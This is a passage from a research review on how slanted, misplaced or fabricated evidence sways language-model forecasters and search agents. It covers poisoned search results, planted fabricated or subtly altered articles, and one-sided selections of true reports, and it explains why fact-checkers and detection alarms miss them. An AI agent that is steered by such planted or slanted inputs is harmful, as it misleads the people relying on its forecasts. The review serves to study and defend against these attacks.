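Zhang and colleagues tested three agents on each of the four sets, making 12 agent-and-set pairs. The added pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench. In six of the 12 pairs, the fall was clearly larger than chance would explain. Every agent gave the nearby answer on every set, at rates from 5% to 36%.

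How an agent searched seems to have made a large difference. On xbench, the added pages appeared in the search results of both Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash in all 100 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Tongyi opened at least one of these pages in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in only two. Gemini's accuracy on that set fell by just 3.3 points. Gemini may have detected the mismatch from the snippets, or it may simply open fewer pages.

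Repetition may also have contributed. Tongyi DeepResearch answered the original question correctly 49.5% of the time when ten added pages all answered the same nearby question, and 73.0% of the time when the ten pages answered several different ones. One plausible reason is that conflicting answers make it obvious that the pages can't all be about the question asked.

Three people checked a sample of 40 nearby answers and confirmed 34 as correct answers to the rewritten questions, so some of the evidence may have been false. All 40 were wrong for the original questions, which still makes the experiment a good test of whether agents match evidence to a question.

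As a simple defence, Zhang and colleagues told an agent to keep the original question's constraints fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With GPT-5 mini on xbench, this cut adoption of the nearby answer from 20.7% to 14.3% and hardly changed accuracy without the added pages. But accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the runs that avoided the nearby answer still got the question wrong.

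### How much the right passage helps

In the search experiments, an agent could fail because it used the wrong page or because it never found the right one. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *MisleadQA* by giving models the passages directly. A typical question asked for a state's minimum wage on a given date. The misleading passage gave the true figure for another date or another state. A matching false passage attributed the same figure to the date and state in the question.

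The six models, all open and fairly small, had already answered the questions correctly without help. The true but misplaced passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false passage 75.4% of the time. When Wang and colleagues added the correct passage, the error rate fell to 0.9% with the misplaced passage, but only to 21.0% with the false one. The two true passages don't conflict, so a model given both can easily use the one that answers the question. A false passage contradicts the correct one, so the model has to choose which to rely on.

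This suggests that true but misplaced evidence misleads forecasters most when the right evidence is missing. Finding the right evidence can nearly undo the effect, so searching widely should help. However, the passages were single sentences that stated their dates and places, and the mismatch might be much harder to notice in a long news article.

When the correct passage was missing, recognising the mismatch helped the models but didn't always prevent errors. In a separate test, they correctly said that the misplaced passage didn't apply 62.4% of the time, but they had still chosen its wrong answer on 20.3% of those questions. Error rates varied by type of mismatch, from 7.6% for one group of questions about places to 73.6% for questions about different people or things with the same name. One model, OLMo 2, did much worse than the others and raised the average error rate from about 21%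 to 29%.

Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors from misplaced passages, from 29.3% to 15.1%, but mostly because the models declined to answer. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, partly because the instruction also told the models not to fall back on their own knowledge. A forecaster can't decline to answer, since it has to give a probability even when no passage settles the question.

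### Reports about another deadline or criterion

Forecasting questions have exact deadlines and resolution rules that news stories usually don't follow, so a true report can easily be about a similar event rather than the one in question. In the "Gulf of America" case described earlier, the reports that Google Maps had changed its label were true, but the question was about WorldAtlas. In an example from *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a question used the abbreviation MATS for an academic programme, but the news results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model based its forecast on when registration for the truck show usually opens.

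A different deadline can change a forecast greatly. Suppose the question asks whether the tram line will open before 1 July, and a newspaper accurately reports a transport analyst's 10 May forecast of an 80% chance that it will open by the end of the year. If the chance of opening were the same each day until the line opened, 80% over the remaining 235 days would imply only about 29% over the 51 days to the end of June. A forecaster that copied the analyst's figure would be 51 percentage points too high. Knowing that the new brakes weren't due until late June would justify a forecast below 29%.

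The word "open" can cause the same problem. Suppose the question counts the line as open only when paying passengers can ride it, and a true report says that the mayor will open the line at a ceremony on 20 June. The ceremony has a 90% chance of going ahead. If it does, there is a 40% chance that passenger service starts before July, because the first trams may carry only invited guests. If it doesn't, the chance is 2%. The forecast should be

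0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.36.

The ceremony report is useful evidence, but a model that treats the ceremony as the opening will forecast 90%.

A report about a nearby event is often the best evidence a forecaster has, whereas in the quizzes, the number of staff hired in 2023 is a wrong answer to a question about 2024. Even in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, nearby information sometimes helped. On one set of questions, the added pages raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one case, the nearby answer was the title of a video game, and Gemini used it to work out the name of the game's main character, which the question asked for.

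A forecaster that discarded every report with a different deadline or criterion would lose most of its evidence, since no article published in May can report whether the tram opened before July. The instruction to check constraints could still help if the model noted each report's event and date, then estimated how likely the event in the question would be with and without the reported event. For the ceremony, the model would look for the date passenger service starts, which the city may have published on a different page.

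## How far true material moves forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how far slanted evidence moves a model's forecasts. In such a test, a model would answer forecasting questions with known outcomes after reading only true articles chosen to favour one answer. Researchers would then compare its probability with the one it gave after reading a fair sample of the same coverage. The closest studies measured how ordinary news and fabricated articles affect forecasts, and how far true posts change a model's belief in a rumour. Their results allow a rough guess at the effect of slanted evidence.

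### Real news about the war in Ukraine

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, came closest. They collected 111 questions about Ukraine from the prediction market Polymarket, 65 of them about whether one side would capture a particular place by a given date. Models forecast each market's price up to a week ahead. In one condition, the models received only a description of the market and its recent prices. In another, they also received a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments.

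For forecasts a week ahead, the extra material raised the predicted chance of capture by 0.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest increase could be random variation. The shifts are small, but the models always had the market price, which is usually close to the next week's price. A forecaster estimating a probability from the news alone could shift much more.

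When the extra material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that English coverage is biased. That baseline is too low, because only three of the 65 places were captured in time. Most of the prices were therefore heading to zero, and almost any upward push would usually have been wrong.

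Other results fit the idea of slanted coverage better. Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the models' forecasts of capture by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the English material didn't harm the forecasts as much on the 46 questions about diplomacy. Still, nobody picked the articles to mislead or checked that they were all true. They came from sources ranging from the major news agencies to partisan websites.

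### Genuine articles compared with fabricated ones

Zhang and Stadie tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets and similar sites. In their main experiment, each model read a fabricated article followed by four genuine passages. Of the forecasts that had contradicted the fabricated article, 82% on share prices and 74% on prediction-market questions switched to match it.

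The control was a genuine recent article that the system had not found for itself, put in the same position on another 57 share questions and 90 market questions. A decision counted as changed if it switched between "up", "down" and "no call" for a share, or moved across 50% for a market question. The genuine article changed 22% of the share decisions and 17% of the market decisions, while the fabricated one changed 64% and 52%. On shares, the fabricated article moved the predicted return by a median of 1.0 percentage point and the genuine article by 0.2.

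Some of those decisions would have changed anyway. When Zhang and Stadie simply reran a forecaster, 18% of its share decisions changed. About 7% of market decisions changed in runs where the search had missed the planted article. These runs differed from the control in other ways, so subtracting one figure from another gives only a rough estimate. The genuine article seems to have changed about one market decision in ten and perhaps very few share decisions.

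The control doesn't show what a slanted true article would do. Zhang and Stadie chose the genuine articles for being recent, regardless of which answer they supported. Some probably supported the forecast the model had already made, and others may have had little to do with the question. The fabricated articles were all about the event being forecast and favoured one answer. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to the invented claim, but relevance and direction could explain part of it. A genuine report that the tram had failed its safety trial would rightly change far more than 22% of forecasts about the opening date, so 22% isn't an upper limit on the effect of slanted evidence.

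In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Stadie took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each to favour the attacker's side. The altered articles reversed 32% of the forecasts that opposed them. Wholly invented articles reversed 74% on a similar set of questions, and 17% reversed when a forecaster was run again. So an attacker who has to work within a real story seems to lose more than half of the effect. Someone who publishes only true statements has even less freedom, although they can choose among many stories.

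The effect also varied with the topic, the forecast horizon and the forecasting system. Fabricated articles reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on politics but only 51% on sport. They reversed 72% of forecasts about share prices a week ahead and 54% of those a month ahead. When the AIA Forecaster ran on three fast models, 54% of its forecasts reversed, compared with 80% for a single model. Most of that protection came from dilution, since each of its agents read about 22 passages instead of five. A publisher with many true reports to choose from could overcome dilution by supplying more of them.

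Seeing opposing evidence may not lead a model to a moderate forecast. When Zhang and Stadie gave a model two fabricated articles with opposite messages, 83% of its written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. The attacker's article still reversed 41% of opposing forecasts, down from 80% without the opposing article.

### Balanced articles and ordinary news

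Lu and Zhang reported changes in probability, which are easier to compare with the effects of slant. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters ran on two small open models and could search only articles collected before each question's forecast date. For each question, Lu and Zhang added five articles that either covered the topic evenly or supported one answer. The table gives the average change in the probability of "yes".

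| Forecaster | Five balanced articles | Five fabricated articles favouring yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.036 | +0.215 | +0.179 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cautious version | +0.070 | +0.290 | +0.221 |
| Hermes 3 8B | +0.029 | +0.157 | +0.127 |

Repeating a Qwen forecast with nothing added changed it by 0.06 on average, ignoring direction. Balanced articles raised forecasts by about as much on average, but that average takes direction into account, so random increases and decreases nearly cancel out over 500 questions. The rise is therefore probably real, though it may have little to do with what the articles said, because these small models tended to give higher probabilities when they had more documents to read.

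Ordinary news had a surprisingly large effect. The Qwen forecaster's average probability was 0.33 without searching and 0.49 when it searched the archive, before anyone had added anything to it. Only 15% of the events happened, so genuine coverage moved the average forecast 0.16 in the wrong direction, nearly as far as the 0.179 in the table. The forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than always answering 50%.

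One possible reason is that journalists report proposals, negotiations and rumours of deals much more often than they report that nothing has changed. A small model may take this activity as a sign that the event is coming. Lu and Zhang mention two cases in which genuine coverage misled the forecaster: a reported letter of apology from Zelensky to Trump, and a media deal between ESPN and the National Football League. They suggest that the model treats anything on the topic as strong evidence. Better systems seem to have less of this problem, since searching improved the AIA Forecaster's scores considerably.

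The second row of the table shows that a forecaster can be more accurate on untouched news and still be easier to mislead. The cautious version had instructions to consider base rates and discount speculation, and it kept at most five highly relevant articles. Its Brier score on untouched news was 0.184, much better than the ordinary version's 0.250, yet the fabricated articles moved its forecasts further. Lu and Zhang attribute this to the stricter filter, which left invented articles with a larger share of what the model read. True but slanted articles about exactly the right question should have the same advantage, and an obscure publisher's name would probably not reduce their effect, since the labels made almost no difference.

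Fabrication can in principle move a forecast at least as far as slanted truth, because someone willing to invent facts can also publish true ones. But the fabricated articles in these experiments could have been stronger, so the figures in the table are not an upper limit on the effect of slanted truth. If a question has one decisive report on one side and dozens of weak ones on the other, hiding the decisive report could move a forecast by more than 0.29. For small models and typical questions, a reasonable guess is that five one-sided true articles would have an average effect between those in the first two columns of the table. There is too little evidence to make a guess for the strongest models.

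### What a single post can do

Hu and colleagues measured the influence of individual true posts in log-odds. On this scale a probability of 50% is 0, 90% is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 nats, and 99% is 4.60. To convert a log-odds value x back into a probability, use

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A step of a given size in nats changes a middling probability a lot and an extreme one very little.

The experiment used 223 feeds about 37 rumours. The feeds were of the kind described earlier, in which true fragments suggest a rumour that none of them establishes. Hu and colleagues gave the feeds to six small open models and calculated the log-odds that each model would call the rumour true. They also showed each model every post alone to find the one that raised its belief most. Then they removed that post from the full feed and, in a separate run, removed a different post at random.

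Removing the most influential post lowered belief by 2.73 nats more than removing a random one (95% interval 2.26 to 3.30). With that difference, a model that would be 90% sure of the rumour after losing a random post would be about 37% sure after losing the most influential one.

The researchers also tried the reverse, inserting the most influential posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting on the same events. Belief in the rumour rose by only 0.08 nats on average (interval −0.04 to +0.20), and in some models it fell. The table shows what the two average effects would mean from different starting points.

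| Starting probability | After a fall of 2.73 nats | After a rise of 0.08 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 37% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 6% | 52% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 10.7% |

Removing the most influential post changed the verdict from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. Even a shift of 2.73 nats often leaves the verdict unchanged, because the verdict changes only when the probability crosses 50%. A model that was 99.9% sure would still be 98.5% sure after losing 2.73 nats.

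The larger effect is probably an overestimate for slanted feeds in general, because Hu and colleagues kept only feeds that had already worked on a reference model, so their sample leaves out those that failed. The two tests also differed in that the removal test compared one missing post with another, while the insertion test compared an extra post with none. Even so, the gap between 2.73 and 0.08 is large, and it suggests that a true post misleads mainly alongside others that point the same way. Adding one suggestive report to full and varied coverage of the tram may therefore move the forecast very little, while determining most of what the forecaster reads could move it a lot.

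A post can strongly influence a forecast without being misleading. In artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, models responded in similar ways to slanted feeds and to feeds that properly supported a conclusion. Removing the report of the failed safety trial from an honest collection would also change a forecast greatly, because the report is good evidence.

Single sentences can have large effects on recent models too. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short everyday scenes, asked how likely a statement about each scene was, and then added a sentence that people had marked as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Across 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the added sentence moved the probability in the expected direction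 by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. That average covers shifts in both directions, so the probability was 32 to 58 points higher after a favourable sentence than after an unfavourable one.

Writing "someone said that" before the sentence weakened its effect by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Most news is also somebody's report, although a named official or newspaper is a better source than "someone". Nobody has established how far the models should have moved, so Jhang does not claim that they moved too far. The scenes were also much simpler than a forecasting question, where several articles can influence the forecast alongside the added sentence.

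### Evidence that models update too little

Other studies have found models slow to respond to news, which might seem to protect them from slant. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduced EvolveCast, a benchmark that pairs 1,613 news items with 203 Metaculus questions. Small open models gave a probability before and after seeing each item. The researchers compared each change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast and described the models' updates as conservative or inconsistent.

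The models were inconsistent. When the researchers asked for two probabilities, the best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or no real change) only 35% of the time. Another matched it 34% of the time, but nearly 49% when they asked it for the direction instead. So part of the difficulty was turning a sensible judgement into a number.

The evidence that the updates were too small is weaker. As Jhang points out, the main results don't directly compare the size of the models' updates with the size of people's. The models also saw only one recent item, while the human forecasters could have read everything published since the question opened. A model that moved less than the community may have responded correctly to that one item. The models also gave their answers on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of two or three percentage points.

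*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports something similar for larger models. On markets that resolved to yes, most models that had read news sources and market data gave lower probabilities than the market did. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially unlikely to give probabilities near 100%. These results describe the final forecasts but don't measure how far any article moved them.

A model can also update too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence. Suppose every relevant report moves a model's forecast by about five percentage points. The model would barely react to news that the tram had failed its safety trial, and it would overreact to a string of posts from impatient passengers. Slanted evidence often consists of many weak reports, so the model would be easy to mislead even though each update is small.

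Genuine news can also make forecasts less accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, four models answered 150 questions with and without up to ten news snippets. Averaged over six subject areas, the snippets raised GPT-5's accuracy from 63% to 66%, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 63% to 61%, DeepSeek-R1's from 63% to 59% and GPT-4.1's from 66% to 63%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. Some changes within single subjects were larger. The news raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% and lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. However, each subject had only 25 questions, and stronger models have since replaced all four.

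### The missing experiment

Two recent projects have already built much of what a direct test would need. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. Researchers can now give any model the search results that were available at the time. Searching again later is not an adequate substitute, because when Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, the results came close to revealing the answer for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters on.

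Their results also show that an honest selection rule can greatly affect forecast accuracy. The four services returned largely different pages for the same queries, and switching from one to another changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. By the formula given earlier, a perfect forecaster's score would worsen by that much if its forecasts were off by about 0.21 on every question.

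The other project, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), compared selections fairly by drawing every feed from one pool of 100 posts about remote work, with equal numbers at each level of opinion and similar amounts of heated language. After a mixed feed, Llama 3.2 3B recommended a remote-first policy in all 50 runs. After a feed that favoured the office, it recommended a hybrid policy instead in 34 of 50. Reordering the same posts had no clear effect. Gemma 4 chose the hybrid policy every time, and three versions of GPT-5.6 showed no statistically reliable change on any of six decisions after reading 45 posts. The posts were invented opinions, and because the models picked from fixed options, the study could have missed shifts in probability.

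A direct test could combine the two designs. For each question, researchers would take the saved search results, remove duplicate stories, and have fact-checkers verify the rest without knowing how it would be used. Other people, who did not know the outcome, would judge which answer each report favoured and how strongly. The model would then read the same number of passages under each of five conditions, shown here for the tram.

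| Condition | What the model reads | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | A sample in the same proportions as the whole pool | The baseline |
| One-sided | Only reports that favour an on-time opening, unedited | Selection |
| Reframed | The balanced sample with cheerful headlines and the bad news lower down | Wording and emphasis |
| Context-stripped | The balanced sample without base rates, conditions or later developments | Omission |
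| Fabricated | The balanced sample with one report replaced by an invented one saying the tram passed its trial | A yardstick for the other three |

A balanced selection of reports would need to match the proportions of the pool, because an equal number from each side can itself mislead. The fact-checkers would also need to recheck the edited reports, since cutting a condition out of a quotation can make it false. Each question would need one version slanted towards yes and another towards no. Otherwise, a general tendency to forecast higher after reading more, like the one in Lu and Zhang's small models, could be mistaken for an effect of slant.

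The model should give a probability several times under each condition and after reading the whole pool. The gap between its one-sided forecast and its whole-pool forecast would be the closest measure of slant. The main runs should hide the market price, which probably kept the forecasts in the Ukraine study from moving. A second set of runs could show the price, and a third could add the slanted articles to an archive and let the model do its own searches.

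The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. With 500 questions, Lu and Zhang's average shifts had a margin of error of about 0.015. If the effects of slanted articles varied about as much, the 144 questions that Tao and colleagues could score would give a margin of about 0.03. That is small enough to detect an average shift of 0.05, but comparing politics with sport, or one kind of slant with another, would take more questions.

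Researchers would also need to score the forecasts separately according to whether the slanted articles favoured the right or the wrong answer. Otherwise gains in one group can hide losses in the other, as happened with Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles. Those articles raised accuracy from 46% to 86% when they favoured the right answer and cut it from 50% to 15% when they favoured the wrong one.

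## Why fact-checkers and falsity detectors pass slanted evidence

A forecasting system could try to protect itself by running falsity detectors on what it reads. Some of these tools compare statements with published sources, while others judge whether a passage looks invented. They can expose some fabrications, but they help much less against the accurate reports about the last rail, the minister and the season tickets.

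### How a fact-checker handles a slanted article

Automated fact-checkers extract claims from a text, retrieve evidence about each claim and give a verdict. Suppose one receives an article that combines the three tram reports under the headline "Summer trams in sight".

The extraction step might use a method like Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They designed it for answers written by language models, but it would treat a news article in much the same way. It splits the text into sentences, drops anything that can't be verified, clears up ambiguous wording where the context allows, and breaks the rest into short claims that make sense on their own. It would probably drop the headline as too vague and keep three claims, about what the builder did, what the minister said and what the bus company stopped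 selling.

Extraction therefore removes much of what slants the article, including the headline, the order of the facts and the hint that together they point to a June opening. But the forecaster still reads the original, because extraction changes only the checker's copy.

Metropolitansky and Larson require extracted claims to be true whenever the source text is true. An extractor that meets this requirement produces only accurate claims from an accurate but slanted article.

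They also argue that context missing from a claim matters only if adding it would change the verdict. That is sensible for finding false statements. But the claim that the bus company stopped selling season tickets is still true after a reader learns that the company does this every spring. That fact changes how much the claim should move a forecast, which the verdict doesn't measure.

In the retrieval step, the checker searches for each claim and finds the builder's announcement, a recording of the radio interview and a notice on the bus company's website. The search about the minister is most likely to find the failed trial, because her remark mentions it. Even if it does, the checker tests only whether she made the remark, which she did. It therefore marks all three claims as supported.

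Human fact-checkers do more than this. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, describes a nine-stage professional routine. In one stage, the checker specifies the claim to test, including its period, population and measure. A journalist at this stage might decide that the tram article amounts to the claim that the line is on schedule, which is false. In a later stage, fact-checkers correct published verdicts when the evidence changes. A mid-April verdict that the line was on schedule might have been right at the time, but it would have needed correcting after the trial failed on the 28th. Kekatos and colleagues found that automated systems largely leave out both stages, and that none of the works they reviewed specified either formally.

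### Identical verdicts for balanced and slanted sets

Even a perfect fact-checker would pass slanted evidence. Suppose the pool of 20 true reports on the bill contains 12 favourable reports and eight unfavourable ones. One set of five might have three favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, in the same proportion as the pool, while another might have five favourable reports. The fact-checker would mark every report in both sets as true, so it would return the same five verdicts for each.

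A reader who took the five reports as a fair sample would forecast 39% after reading the balanced set, 76% after the favourable set and 5% after the unfavourable set. A fact-checker would rate all five reports in each set "true".

The argument applies to any test whose verdict on a passage depends only on whether it is true. The reports in the pool are all true, so such a test gives them all the same verdict. Every set of five reports therefore gets the same list of verdicts, and no score calculated from that list can distinguish one set from another.

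Real fact-checkers make mistakes, which can make the lists differ. If a checker wrongly rejects one true report in ten at random, it will reject an average of half a report from each set of five, so its rejections don't indicate which set is slanted. If it rejects some kinds of true report more often than others, the lists may differ systematically, but either set could have more rejections. For example, a checker that distrusted bad news would reject more reports from the balanced set than from the favourable one.

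The argument does not apply to a test that compares the set with the pool. Someone who knew that 12 of the 20 reports were favourable could work out that a random draw of five would be all favourable about 5% of the time, and might reasonably suspect selection. Tools built to find omissions attempt something similar. The argument also does not apply to a test that judges the overall impression a passage creates, as the journalist did with the tram article. Both approaches need information from outside the passage, and for open news nobody has a complete list of the pool.

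### Conclusions that nobody can check yet

A fact-checker can catch slant about past events by checking the conclusion that an article leads readers to draw. In the Charlie Hebdo case, for example, a checker could look for a record of the order in which people died.

A forecast is about the future, so nobody can check it yet. Fact-checking research usually sets predictions aside. For example, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) discarded claims about future events as unverifiable when they built the dataset *AVeriTeC* from the work of professional fact-checkers.

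A checker can still test claims about the present that the forecast depends on. "The line is on schedule" and "the tram is ready to carry passengers" were both false on 10 May. But the article makes neither claim, so someone has to think of them first. Many forecasts also don't depend so heavily on a single present fact. An article that quotes three optimistic economists may lead readers to put the chance of a recession at 10% when the full evidence supports 30%. Whether or not the recession happens, the outcome would not make either probability false.

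### Tests on one-sided and invented passages

Wu and Saxena ran a fact-checker, WikiCheck, on the one-sided passages they had used to slant a model's answers. WikiCheck compares each sentence with Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Wu and Saxena report the average share of sentences that lacked enough information and the average share of the rest that were supported. The table combines these averages to show roughly how WikiCheck marked every 100 sentences.

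| Passages | Not enough information | Supported | Refuted | Supported share of checkable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71 | 18 | 11 | 63% |
| One-sided, leaning one way | 69 | 23 | 8 | 73% |
| One-sided, leaning the other way | 68 | 25 | 7 | 79% |

The one-sided passages had fewer refuted sentences than the ordinary ones, so a system that dropped the passages with the most refuted sentences would tend to keep the one-sided passages and lose some of the ordinary ones.

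However, WikiCheck refuted 21% to 27% of the checkable sentences in the one-sided passages, so the test doesn't establish that those passages were entirely true. They may have contained fewer errors than that, because WikiCheck relies on Wikipedia and yet refuted 37% of the checkable sentences in the ordinary passages, which were Wikipedia pages. Wu and Saxena suggest that some sentences are accurate only in context and that the tool sometimes makes mistakes. WikiCheck also reached no verdict on about 70% of sentences, partly because many of them were definitions or descriptions rather than claims. It could not pick out the one-sided passages, but a better checker might find invented details in them.

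News is even harder to check than encyclopedia text because it is new. Zhang and Stadie took 195 sets of five passages, each with one fabricated article and four genuine ones. They showed each passage on its own to four recent models and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. Since there were four times as many genuine passages, only about a third of the flagged passages were fabricated.

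The models couldn't look anything up, and all the events had happened after their training data ended. A real event unknown to a model looks much like an invented one. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time, so they could detect some difference. But a forecaster doesn't get that hint. If all five passages were true but slanted, the hint would be wrong, and a model that followed it would have to label an accurate passage as fabricated.

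A slanted set of true reports should do about as well on this test as any other genuine news. A filter that removed every flagged passage would discard nearly half of the slanted set and nearly half of the balanced coverage. It could also add slant if models are more likely to flag surprising events, which nobody seems to have tested here. The filter might then remove the report of the failed safety trial and keep the minister's routine optimistic remarks.

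Zhang and Stadie also found that a real article with one altered figure could get past a filter that caught entirely made-up articles. An article with no altered facts contains even less for such a filter to detect.

Thin sourcing is another possible warning sign. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor agent in the AIA Forecaster flagged that the event appeared in only one wire report or was missing from other coverage. It rarely acted on this, because it could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident. True reports would trigger this warning less often, since other outlets may well have covered the same events. A search for corroboration would confirm that the tram builder finished the tracks early, and might lead the forecaster to give the slanted article more weight.

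### An alarm based on how a model reacts

Slant might still be detectable from its effect on the reader. Hu and colleagues explored this with the feeds of true posts that led models to believe rumours. They measured the shift in log-odds that each post caused when a model read it alone, and called the standard deviation of these shifts within a feed its response dispersion. Dispersion is high when some posts move the model much more than others, or when they move it in different directions.

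At first, dispersion looked useful for spotting misleading feeds. When a misleading feed was compared with one of ordinary reporting, the misleading feed had the higher dispersion about 72% of the time. The model's overall belief in the rumour was a much weaker guide, identifying the misleading feed 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the ordinary feeds differed from the misleading ones in many ways, including how they had been written, so Hu and colleagues repeated the test in their artificial worlds, where they could tell exactly what each set of posts supported. They flagged any feed whose dispersion exceeded that of 90% of feeds made from short, plain fragments. With this threshold, they also flagged between 81% and 100% of feeds that properly supported their conclusion.

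The alarm seems to have responded mainly to how the posts were written. Misleading feeds nearly always had higher dispersion than short fragments. But when Hu and colleagues used the same writing process on randomly chosen relevant facts, dispersion barely distinguished the resulting posts from the misleading feeds. For one model, Qwen3-8B, properly supported feeds usually had higher dispersion than misleading ones.

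The tram example shows how a measure like this can flag the wrong set of reports. Suppose the reports about the last rail, the minister and the season tickets raise a model's log-odds by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 nats, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. If the report about the failed trial, which lowers the log-odds by 3 nats, replaces the one about the minister, the standard deviation rises to 1.9. An alarm based on dispersion would therefore be more likely to go off for the second set, even though it is more informative.

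### Vaccine stories that fact-checkers did not flag

The clearest sign that this gap matters outside the laboratory comes from a study of people rather than models. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the United States affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. It combines experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning.

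Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports researchers' estimate that content that encouraged doubts about vaccines, but that fact-checkers had not flagged, reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. One example of the unflagged content is a factual article about a young, healthy person who died after a vaccination.

The figure of 46 is a ratio of total effects, which depend on how persuasive each item was and how many people saw it. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged misinformation but reached far more people. The unflagged content must therefore have had more than 46 times as many views.

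A true story about a death soon after vaccination can mislead by omitting how many such deaths would have happened anyway. Suppose ten million young adults are vaccinated, and one in a thousand people their age dies each year. Even if the vaccine is harmless, about 190 of those vaccinated will die within a week of their injection. A reporter could write an accurate article about each death, and a fact-checker who confirmed the name, the date and the vaccination would have no reason to call it false.

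The study doesn't show that fact-checking is ineffective against falsehoods. Flagged misinformation may have had so little effect partly because Facebook limited its spread after fact-checkers flagged it. Some unflagged content may also have been false, since fact-checkers can't review everything. And the estimates concern people's stated intentions, so they can't be converted into an effect on a language model's forecast. But they do show that a system can remove most of the impact of falsehoods and still leave a much larger source of error untouched.

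### A label for cherry-picked evidence

Some fact-checking systems do have a verdict for claims that are true but misleading. AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and sorts them into four classes: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The fourth class covers both claims on which sources disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out important context.

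The dataset breaks the evidence for each claim into questions and answers, averaging 2.6 questions per claim. Whether a half-truth gets the right label can depend on which questions someone asks. For the claim about season tickets, asking only "Has the bus company stopped selling them?" leads to a verdict of supported. Adding "Does it stop selling them every spring?" could change the verdict to cherry-picking, provided the checker knew the claim was being used as evidence about the tram.

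Only about 300 of the claims have this label, between 6% and 8% of each part of the dataset, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system handles them. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on the 500 development claims, and the best chose the right label 75.2% of the time. A system that never used the cherry-picking label could score up to 92.4%, and one that always answered "refuted" would score 61%.

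In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models 150 AVeriTeC claims with the conflicting or cherry-picking label, along with the evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could choose any of the four verdicts. Xu counted how often they chose "supports" or "refutes" for these claims, which called for neither.

A panel of three older models, deciding by majority vote, gave a directional verdict, such as "refutes," on 18.7% of the claims. Four newer models, judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The panel answered "refutes," with an average confidence of 0.96, to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted that claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wore N95 masks for long periods.

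| Judge | Returned a direction, instructions favouring the conflict label | Returned a direction, neutral instructions | Recognised the conflict in its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | Test not reliable for this model |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 29 of 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 28 of 45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | Test not reliable for this model |

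The main instructions strongly encouraged the conflict label by listing situations that called for it, warning against labeling such cases "refutes" and giving three examples. When Xu only named and briefly explained the four labels, every model returned a direction on at least about 60% of the claims. A fact-checking tool with ordinary instructions may therefore do much worse than the headline figures.

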